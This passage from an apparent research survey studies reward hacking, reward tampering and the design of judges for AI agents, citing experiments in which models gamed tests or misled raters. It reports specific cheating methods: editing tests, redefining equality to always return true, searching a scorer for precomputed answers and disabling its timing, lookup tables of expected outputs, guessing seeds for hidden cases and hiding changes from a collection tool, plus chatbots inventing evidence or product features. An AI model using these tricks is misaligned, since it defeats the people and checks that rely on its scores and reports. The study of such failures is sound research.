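- **The prediction-seeking agent** earns its score by predicting its next observation, so it makes the box output something predictable.
- **The knowledge-seeking agent** tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It avoids constant use of the box, because its own invented observations would teach it little about the world.

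The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to benefit from overwriting their observations, but the reward-seeking agent can overwrite only the reward and leave the rest intact. It then sees the world as well as before but has no reason to use what it sees to do the task.

Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified version, the best reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact. Such an agent would have good reason to watch the world closely, but only for threats to itself. These agents have unlimited computing power, and much of the paper's argument is informal, so it shows what maximising such rewards would favour, not what present systems do.

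### When the reward signal may be wrong

An agent might avoid these traps if it treated its reward as evidence of what people want, instead of as the thing to maximise. In the checker example, it would ignore a broken checker's result and keep working honestly, so the information that halved the true score would do no harm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies how far this can work.

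In Everitt and colleagues' model, each state of the world has a true reward, but the agent observes a possibly corrupted version of it. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a house robot's reward sensor and produce the maximum reading. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than an agent that knows how the world works.

They first show that, without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can do well in every possible world. The argument is similar to the one about the payroll server the agent cannot see.

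1. Take any world in which the true rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. Build a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and change the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same.
3. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to exactly 1 per step, so anything it gains in one it loses in the other.

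Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes might be choosing correctly, or the cake reward might be the corrupted one.

The second, more surprising result is that an agent can do almost as badly as possible whether it maximises observed reward or its best estimate of true reward. This holds even under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions that only a few states are corrupt, many states have high true reward, and the agent can move freely and stay where it likes. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the worst-case loss approaches 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. Aiming for true reward does not help, because the agent's only evidence about each state comes from that state. If the robot observes a high reward in the shower, nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict it.

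One solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can check each state's reward either from a state known to be free of corruption or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. If at most one state can be corrupt, three are enough because at least two of the three reports will be correct.

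Better observation helps here, provided the agent is trying to estimate the true reward and the extra reports do not all share a fault. The proof covers faults that depend on where the agent is when it receives the report. It does not cover a supervisor who is mistaken about the shower, because that supervisor would give the same wrong answer in every room.

When such cross-checks are unavailable, Everitt and colleagues propose quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among options that score above some threshold instead of always taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step on average. They tested it in a small grid where one tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and other tiles were truly worth 0.9.

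| Agent | Tiles worth 0.9 | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward-maximiser (Q-learning) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary reward-maximiser (Q-learning) | 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The ordinary agent always knew exactly which tile it was on, and it still spent almost all its time on the corrupt one. Quantilisation helped a great deal with four good tiles but very little with one, and its results varied widely from run to run. It protects the true objective only when honest ways of scoring well greatly outnumber the exploits. ("Agents that learn from the outcomes they observe" covers other ways of limiting how hard training optimises for consequences.)

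### Removing the incentive to tamper

The delusion box and the short-circuited sensor both allow reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. An agent can change the reward function, for instance by influencing the feedback that trains it, or it can corrupt the function's inputs. A self-driving car would do the latter if it exploited a GPS bug to appear to have arrived.

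In the second case, the effect of better observation depends on whether the agent and the reward function share sensors. If a cleaning robot uses one camera for both navigation and its reward, covering the camera stops it from seeing where it is going. If the designer adds a separate camera for navigation, the robot can cover the first one and still navigate. Better observation can thus strengthen the agent's incentive to tamper, even though the new camera gives it no information about how the reward works. This suggests improving the reward function's sensors along with the agent's.

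The 2021 paper also analyses several designs under which tampering would earn the agent nothing.

| Design | How it removes the incentive | What it requires or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Judge future plans by the present reward function | Changing the function later does not make a plan look better now | Some versions will resist correction by the user |
| Treat user feedback as evidence of the intended reward | Corrupting the evidence only makes it less useful | The agent needs a correct account of how feedback relates to what users want |
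| Use the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | The agent's real actions cannot change that choice | The agent may ignore a genuine correction |
| Base the reward on the full history of actions and observations | The reward can take account of how the agent came to see what it sees | Such rewards are hard to design |
| Base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world | A robot that closes its eyes still believes the office is dirty | The reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly |

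A small simulated world shows why the details of the first design matter. The agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that judges plans the same way but ignores that effect when planning does not try to avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

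Better observation clearly helps the last design in the table, by the researcher Bill Hibbard, because the agent's beliefs can reflect progress on the task only if its observations sometimes reveal that progress. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model of its environment, but argues that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

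These designs assume conditions that may not hold in real systems, such as the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. They also don't solve the problem of choosing a good reward, as Everitt and colleagues note, so they would not stop the payroll agent from storing the four visible answers in a table.

More frequent feedback does not necessarily fix a badly chosen reward either. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) draws on a 1999 result about bonuses for progress. Let φ(s) be any measure of how promising a state s looks, and γ the agent's discount factor for future reward. Adding a bonus of γφ(s′) − φ(s) whenever the agent moves from s to s′ helps it learn faster without changing which policy is best. If the best policy under the original reward is an exploit, it stays the best, and the agent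 may find it sooner.

### More testing in a simulated epidemic

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in four environments and varied how capable the agents were. In most experiments they changed the size of the agent's neural network, but in one they tested the effect of better observation directly by changing how well the agent could see.

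That experiment used a simulation of COVID-19 based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent received test results, but not the true number of infections, then tightened, relaxed or kept the social-distancing rules. The proxy combined the number of infections with the severity of the rules. The true objective also included the political cost of the rules. Pan and colleagues improved the agent's observations by randomly testing a larger share of the population.

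With more testing, the agents earned a similar proxy reward but a slightly lower true reward. The flat proxy reward is consistent with Good's theorem, which implies that more testing could not have lowered an ideal agent's proxy reward. The true reward would be expected to fall if the agents used the extra information in ways that carried a political cost.

A related result suggests how this could happen. In the same simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than agents with smaller ones. Acting early kept hospital use and the average severity of the rules low, but it meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection. More testing might have the same effect by revealing an outbreak before hospitals fill up. The experiment does not establish this, because Pan and colleagues describe the change in behaviour only for larger networks.

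The new information in this experiment was about the epidemic, not about a fault in the scoring. In the checker example, information about the task was harmless because good work raised both scores. Here the proxy omitted something people cared about, so even accurate information about the task could help the agent make the wrong trade-off. Tests that revealed public anger would not have helped either, since the agent had no reward for avoiding it. The safest information is therefore about effects that the proxy and the true objective score the same way.

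This evidence is modest because it comes from one environment and one proxy, and the decline was small. The agents were small networks trained from scratch on a single task, so they lacked the general knowledge that might lead a language model to notice that its instructions had left out public opinion. Greater capability does not always have this effect, either. Four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues studied did not cause a drop in true reward, and in one version of an Atari game, larger networks did better on both measures.

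A stronger test would vary information about the task separately from information about the scoring. The cleaning gridworld of 2026 is useful for this because its designers set the gap between the proxy and the true reward in advance and can measure both exactly. An experimenter could show some agents where the dirt is, show others where the reward is faulty, and compare the true scores. If the checker example is a good guide, agents shown the dirt should clean more than agents given neither kind of information, and agents shown the faults should clean less.

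## Judges that see the outcome and judges that see only the agent's account

When a person or a model judges an agent to set its reward, how closely the reward matches the agent's real effects depends on what the judge can see. In an early example from 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. A person watched pairs of short clips of a robot and chose the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the robot to maximise it. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a robot to do a backflip.

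OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand in the camera's line of sight so that it only seemed to grasp it. The human raters rewarded this because a real grasp and a hand in front of the object can look alike on flat video. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the raters to judge.

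### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models training on feedback from a rater who sees only part of the state of the world, such as a log file, while the agent sees all of it. The rater guesses what happened and rates that guess. With enough ratings, training favours the policy that looks best to the rater, which may not be the policy with the highest true value.

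In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install a software library. Suppose, with numbers chosen to fit the paper's analysis, that half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 5 to the user, a failure −1, and skipping the job 0. A failure always leaves an error message, but a success leaves none, so the user can't tell a success from a skipped job. The agent can prove it succeeded by turning on detailed logging, but the user dislikes long logs, so a success is then worth only 4.

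The table compares the true value of each choice with its value to two users. The distrustful user thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success, and the trusting user thinks the chance is 90%.

| What the agent does | True value | Value to the distrustful user | Value to the trusting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
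| Skips the installation | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The trusting user values a silent log at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An agent that skips the installation gets 4.5 every time, but one that tries gets it only when the installation works. Training on this user's ratings therefore produces an agent that does nothing, while training on the distrustful user's ratings produces one that always fills the log.

Lang and colleagues name and define both failures by comparison with the truly best policy, which here is to install quietly.

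- **Deceptive inflation** means that a policy gets better ratings than the best policy and makes the rater overestimate it by more, on average. Skipping the job does this with the trusting user, who overestimates it by 4.5.
- **Overjustification** means that a policy makes the rater underestimate it by less, but has a lower true value. Detailed logging does this with the distrustful user. It removes an average underestimate of 2.25, at a real cost of 0.5.

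Assuming that each state always produces the same observation, they prove that at least one of these failures must occur if training on the ratings produces a policy that isn't truly the best and the best policy doesn't get the top rating. A policy's rated value is its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. So if the trained policy has a higher rated value than the best policy but a lower true value, its average overestimate must be larger than the best policy's, or its average underestimate must be smaller.

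Making the user more or less trusting would not help in this example. If t is the probability the user assigns to a silent success, skipping is worth 5t to the user and installing quietly is worth 2.5t − 0.5, which is always less. But if the user could see a list of installed software, the ratings would match the true values and installing quietly would score higher. A user who knew how often this agent skipped the job would also rate it correctly, but raters seldom know this.

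Another remedy is to keep the rater's limited view and correct for it in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations, using exact knowledge of what the rater saw and believed. Training with the correction found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent could suppress error messages, and the log of a successful installation looked the same whether or not it had, so nobody could infer from the ratings how the user felt about the difference. In practice, developers would also have to estimate each rater's beliefs, which is much harder than giving the rater a better view.

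### Learning to convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the problem on real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that imitates people's judgements. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They had too few human ratings of programs to build such a reward, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. A pilot had shown that people checking programs mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

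Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
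| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. On the reading questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. The evaluators had not become careless, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

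In the programming experiment, evaluators could run the programs on any input they chose, so they observed real behaviour, but only a little of it. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on those tests. A judge who sees the outcome can therefore still be misled if training has fitted the work to the part of the outcome that the judge usually checks.

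When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The models were weak by today's standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the experiments show that a model can learn to mislead people even when no one designed the reward to encourage it.

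### Rating after the consequences

If raters make mistakes because they have to guess what will happen, developers could let them see the outcome before rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with shopping chatbots. The chatbot had access to the true features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation had shown the customer the result of the purchase.

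The immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said two products had it, though none did. The chatbot trained on later ratings told the truth. It had less to gain from a false claim, because the customer would discover the real resolution before rating the conversation.

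The simulation does not have to be perfect for this to work. Liang and colleagues kept the conversation out of the simulator's input, so the chatbot could not influence the simulated outcome through what it told the customer. If the simulator had been given the chatbot's claims and treated them as true, this protection would have been lost.

In a test of the results on people, 200 participants each shopped with one of the two chatbots. True utility was −1 for buying a product that did not meet the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

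| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good in the immediate ratings, but customers of the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Both chatbots could see the products' true features, so the difference came from what the rater knew and when.

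The effect also extended beyond shopping. The original model averaged 0.44 on a general hallucination benchmark, where higher scores are better. It averaged 0.43 after training on immediate shopping ratings and 0.50 after training on the later ratings.

Judging the advice in hindsight was easy here because one fact about the product usually determined whether it was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. The training ratings also came from a language model playing the customer. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not have noticed if a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

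### One signup page under three judges

These studies varied how models were trained. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (July 2026), Park and Choi held the agent fixed and varied only the judge that decided whether to keep its work. Their experiment followed an incident on a live website. An agent there had approved all 57 evaluated rounds of its own work while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero, which Park and Choi call a progress mirage.

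The agent's task was to edit a website's signup pages so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator measured the effect of each edit on a fixed group of artificial visitors. Their chance of signing up depended on whether the page had a clear signup button or link, the size of the page, the number of signup steps, and the length of the text. The simulator reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so a harmful edit could not look like an improvement by luck. The simulator ran on a separate network, and before each run the researchers confirmed that the agent could not reach it.

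Park and Choi ran the experiment three times with each of three judges. Each run had six cycles. In each cycle, the agent made a change to the site and explained it, and the judge accepted or rejected the change. Accepted changes stayed on the site, and rejected ones were rolled back.

- **Self-report** accepted a change if the agent edited the files and explained why the edit would help.
- **The transcript judge** was a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default and to beware of decorative edits that make a page larger.
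- **The outcome judge** accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups did not rise in 30 of them (56%). The table gives averages over the three runs with each judge. The site started with 33.3 signups.

| Judge | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Real improvements rejected | Highest signups reached | Final signups |
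|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 6.0 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Transcript judge | 3.0 | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outcome judge | 2.7 | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The outcome judge's zeros are guaranteed by its design, because it accepts a change exactly when the simulator records an improvement. Only the other two judges' results are informative.

One run under self-report shows how the mirage develops. The agent removed two unnecessary steps, and signups rose from 33 to 47. A clearer headline and signup button raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. The agent then added praise from users, an email box and a named testimonial. It claimed that each would help, but together they reduced signups to 91. The agent had used up the obvious improvements, and its next ideas sounded just as good but did harm.

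The transcript judge was more selective, but it still accepted some harmful changes and rejected some helpful ones. It accepted a new banner and list of benefits that reduced signups by 23, and praise from users that reduced them by 10. It rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups, because it judged that they had broken some links. The judge could work out the size of the page from the files, but it could not see how visitors would respond to a larger page.

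The percentages are based on very few cases. The transcript judge evaluated 18 changes. It accepted 5 of the 8 improvements and 4 of the 10 changes that were useless or harmful. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the experiment does not establish that the judge could tell good changes from bad, or how often such judges fail in general.

Park and Choi also set the simulated visitors' responses so that many plausible edits would do nothing or do harm. Other settings would have given different error rates. They defend the choice by citing tests on real websites, where by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas experts favoured failed to help. They also widened their definition of false progress, which in their registered draft covered only changes with exactly zero effect. Under the original definition, all three judges score 0%, because the unproductive changes they accepted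 were all harmful. The wider definition makes more sense, but the change is another reason to treat the result as exploratory.

### When success was visible in the page

Park and Choi included a second task to check that their experiment was not one a transcript judge had to lose. In this task, the page had to meet five written requirements that anyone with the files could check, such as an email field, exactly three signup steps and between 40 and 80 words of text.

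| Judge | Useless changes among those accepted, signup task | Useless changes among those accepted, written requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56% | 50% |
| Transcript judge | 44% | 0% |
| Outcome judge | 0% | 0% |

The transcript judge now made no errors. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because most of the useless edits on the second task were harmless extras, such as polishing the wording of a page that already met every requirement. Even so, the same judge succeeded once the files contained the evidence it needed. Self-report still failed, even though the agent had the requirements and could have checked its page against them.

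The experiment also offers a clue about whether the agent or the judge benefits more from seeing the outcome. With the outcome judge, the agent normally received the measured change in signups as well as the verdict. In three further runs, the researchers told it only whether the judge had accepted the change. The site finished with an average of 110.0 signups, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from a judge that could reject harmful changes, and little from showing the agent the numbers. (A verdict still told the agent whether signups had risen, and three runs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the numbers.)

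### What the outcome judge missed

Removing email verification was one of the changes that raised simulated signups. The outcome judge accepts such changes, but the transcript judge rejected one because it would inflate the count with unverified signups. This rejection counted as a mistake in the experiment. A real company might well agree with the transcript judge, since fake accounts and mistyped addresses are worth little to it.

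The outcome judge could see the effect on signups perfectly, but signups were only a proxy for what the company wanted. Direct access to the world protects a judge against false reports but does not ensure that it measures the right thing. An agent rewarded by the outcome judge would have good reason to remove every safeguard that slows people down.

Real outcomes are also harder to measure than simulated ones. If a website averages 100 signups a week and they arrive independently, the totals for two weeks will typically differ by about 14 by chance alone. A judge that accepted every apparent rise would often accept changes that reduce signups by 6 a week. To avoid this, it would have to wait longer or run a randomised comparison, and the agent would have no verdict in the meantime.

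### When reading the work is enough

In other experiments, judges have done very well without access to the outcome. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and made it easy to cheat by reading or editing the tests, or by writing the expected answers into their programs. A judge model then read the problem and the finished program, but not the tests, and decided whether the agent had cheated.

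On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. Held-out tests, which a later section discusses, added little. But only 12 of the 308 programs used to compare judges involved cheating, and the reported rates imply that only about four of those were on clearly specified problems. The researchers also mainly hand-checked programs that an automatic method had flagged, so they may have missed cases that no method flagged.

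The judge did worse on nine problems whose tests contradicted the description or accepted only one of several valid answers. GPT-5 missed two cases of cheating among these, both on problems with a wrong test. The agent had written code to match the test's wrong answer, but the judge did not have the test file, so the code may have looked like an honest mistake.

*EVILGENIE* and the signup experiment are easier to reconcile once we consider where that evidence lies. A list of memorised answers is visible in a program, so a careful reader can spot it. The response of visitors to a new banner is not visible in the banner's code. A judge that reads only the agent's work can therefore be reliable if two conditions hold:

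1. What it reads would look different if the work had failed.
2. It checks for that difference without adopting the agent's own mistakes.

In the payroll example, a transcript judge could read the code and see that patch A stores the four visible answers. It could not tell that the server was still running an old copy, because the agent's files and messages would be the same either way. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends that in such cases the judge collect its own evidence by querying the environment, rereading files or rerunning important steps.

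*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how easily an evaluation can hide a failure of the first condition. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs, including four types that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply could not have detected these four types, because the text it saw was identical in the fault-free runs. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, since it flagged many replies whether or not the run was faulty. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the rate at which a judge flags the original, correct runs.

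The same study illustrates the second condition. Seeing every step helped the judge a great deal, but when it had to assess only the final reply, the difference between the two rates was 0.69 for these faults. When its instructions told it to check each step, the difference was 1.00, meaning that it flagged every faulty run and no correct one.

A transcript can lack evidence even when the task is ordinary. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a slide deck to a company group, as requested. The transcript looks harmless, but the group includes an address outside the company, which a judge can discover only by looking up the group's members. The paper adds that the agent under audit writes part of the transcript, which is another reason not to rely on it.

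Screenshots only partly solve the problem. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people judged 120 attempts at tasks in desktop software. A program that read the exact state of the application agreed with them on 113, while a language model with the agent's record and screenshots agreed on 95. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the result can look almost identical on screen. The program was more accurate, but this method requires someone to write a check for each task in advance, and the check may miss harms that person did not think of.

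### When the judge shares the agent's mistakes

An AI judge can misjudge an essay even though the text contains everything needed to assess it. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, where they had GPT-3.5 improve college application essays. One copy of the model scored the essay and suggested changes, another rewrote it, and the two repeated this five times. Human readers scored every version by the same criteria, without knowing its history.

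The AI judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. No training took place, so the agent was gaming the score using only the feedback in its prompt. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stalled after one revision or later declined.

A third copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier versions or comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' scores also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history, even when one of them saw more than in a version of the experiment where the gap was clear. The amount of history alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. The paper suggests that a shared history led both copies to misread the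 criteria in the same way, so the writer made changes that the judge wrongly scored as improvements.

The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and both models are now old. But the same kind of shared error appears in newer coding models that accept their own wrong programs more readily than other models' wrong programs. This also suggests that giving a judge more of the agent's reasoning can make the judge worse. For the payroll repair, a fresh judge with the finished code and read-only access to the server would probably be more reliable than one that had followed the agent's whole argument for why the repair should work.

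## Agents that can see how they are scored

A visible test can show an agent where its work is wrong, or which answer to copy. Agents that can see how they are scored might therefore do better work, cheat more, or both.

An early comparison suggested that agents cheat much more when they can see how they are scored. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported testing an early version of o3 on two sets of tasks. The model reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, occurring in about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it occurred in every run.

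METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. Seeing the function makes it easier to bypass, and may also put the idea of bypassing it into the model's context. In one run, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the step that let the scorer measure the real running time. An agent that knew nothing about the scorer could hardly have written this program.

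METR offers two other explanations, that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that the two sets used different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. METR also searched the two sets for cheating in different ways. On RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores and then read every run in the task families where they had found cheating. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. That model would have had to miss about 98% of the cheating on HCAST to explain the whole difference in cheating between the two sets. In a small check on RE-Bench runs by another AI model, the flagging model found four of the five known cases.

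### Tests that contradict the instructions

A better experiment keeps the tasks the same and changes what the agent can see. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, did this with coding tasks that no agent could pass honestly, like the ones Ghosh later used to study whether models admit to cheating. They started from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which contains short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which contains real software issues. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

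- **One-off:** the test expects one wrong value. For example, the correct answer to a counting problem is 2, but the test demands 3.
- **Conflicting:** the project keeps the original test and adds a second one that demands a different result in the same situation.

The researchers instructed agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test that either the original repair or an empty patch could pass.

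In the main experiment, agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests or added a special case for the tested input. Others redefined the "equals" operator so that every comparison returned true, or made the program count the test's calls and change its answer on the second one.

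Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests, the number of submissions and the option to stop.

| Change to the SWE-bench set-up | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to near zero | Success falls |
| Let agents read the tests but not edit them | Falls most for models that mainly edit tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1 | Success recovers |
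| Allow repeated submissions with feedback | Rises from 33% to 38% on conflicting tasks, averaged over models | Passes rise from 80% to 83% |
| Let agents stop and flag the task for a person | Falls from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3 on conflicting tasks, with a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Success falls slightly |

The near-zero cheating rate with hidden tests is little evidence that the agents had become more honest, because the benchmark counts only successful cheating and hiding the tests removed the opportunity for it. An agent that cannot see that the test requires an output of 3 has no reason to return 3, however willing it is to cheat.

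Read-only access to the tests blocked only one of the four methods that GPT-5 and o3 had used on the conflicting tasks. An agent that can read a test but not change it can still write a special case for it.

### Why hiding the tests also has a cost

Success on ordinary tasks fell when agents could not see the tests, because a sound test contains information about what the user wants. When patch B in the payroll example fails the visible test that expects an amount with pence, the agent can correct its rounding for every employee. It can also hard-code that one amount to pass the test, and file permissions cannot allow the first use of the test while preventing the second.

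Retries involve a similar trade-off. They raised passes on ordinary tasks by 3 points and cheating on impossible ones by 5, but most real tasks presumably have sound tests. Suppose a share m of a company's tasks have contradictory tests. For every 100 tasks, retries then add 3(1 − m) passes on the sound tasks and 5m cheats on the others. If m is 5%, retries add 2.85 passes and 0.25 cheats, a ratio of about 11 to 1. They are then worthwhile unless the harm from an unnoticed cheat is more than about 11 times the value of a correct solution.

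The true ratio is probably somewhat worse. Some of the extra passes on ordinary tasks may also be cheats, since an ordinary benchmark cannot reveal them. Agents might also behave differently over hundreds of attempts than over ten. ("Agents that learn from the outcomes they observe" covers cheating that agents pick up from earlier attempts or from one another.)

Giving the agent an option to stop reduced cheating without hiding anything from it. In the standard set-up, an agent that failed a test had to keep submitting until its turns ran out, so it had no accepted way to end the task honestly. Much of GPT-5's cheating seems to have depended on this restriction. Similarly, agents reported more of their failures when Guo and colleagues dropped a fixed answer format.

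The prompt's wording mattered even more on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with the strict one, which told it to stop if a test contradicted the description and not to tailor its code to the tests. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The agents could see the same tests under every prompt, so seeing them was not enough to make GPT-5 cheat.

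Instructions do not always work this well. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, loosening the prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54% to 66%, so the strict prompt had prevented relatively little cheating. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one RE-Bench task.

### Sound tests that cover too little

Contradictory tests help catch cheating, but visible test suites that are correct but incomplete are a more common problem. *SpecBench* measures this problem as the gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of program size.

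Zhao and colleagues report that the gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap on programs under 10,000 lines was 21 points. On programs over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, which means that the agent passed every visible test and no held-out one.

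In one blatant failure, an agent asked to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, instead wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the test programs to stored results. Other agents built features that worked separately but did not share data, so the features failed when a test combined them.

Having fewer tests per line of code may explain much of the growth. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, and the long ones average 54 for 45,600, a drop from about ten tests per thousand lines to about one. Even an agent working in good faith would miss more problems with so few tests. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, which also suggests that limited ability is part of the cause.

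More attempts against the visible tests did not close the gap. In several settings it widened as the agent kept revising, especially in the worst runs. Of the three methods tested with OpenAI's Codex agent, the largest gap came from a search method that kept whichever version had the best visible score. But every agent in *SpecBench* could see these tests, so the benchmark cannot show how the same agents would have done without them.

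### Long projects with hidden grading

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave newer agents less information about their scoring. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents receive some example cases. A separate program then scores the finished work on hidden cases that the agents can neither read nor query.

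Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. Language models read all 2,912 trials for signs of cheating, and people checked each finding that counted. This review found exploit attempts in 38 trials (1.3%). One agent tried to reconstruct the hidden cases by guessing the random seeds behind them, and another tried to hide some of its changes by editing a tool that collected them. Neither attempt worked. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, and only eight of the 38 trials earned any reward before the researchers set it to zero.

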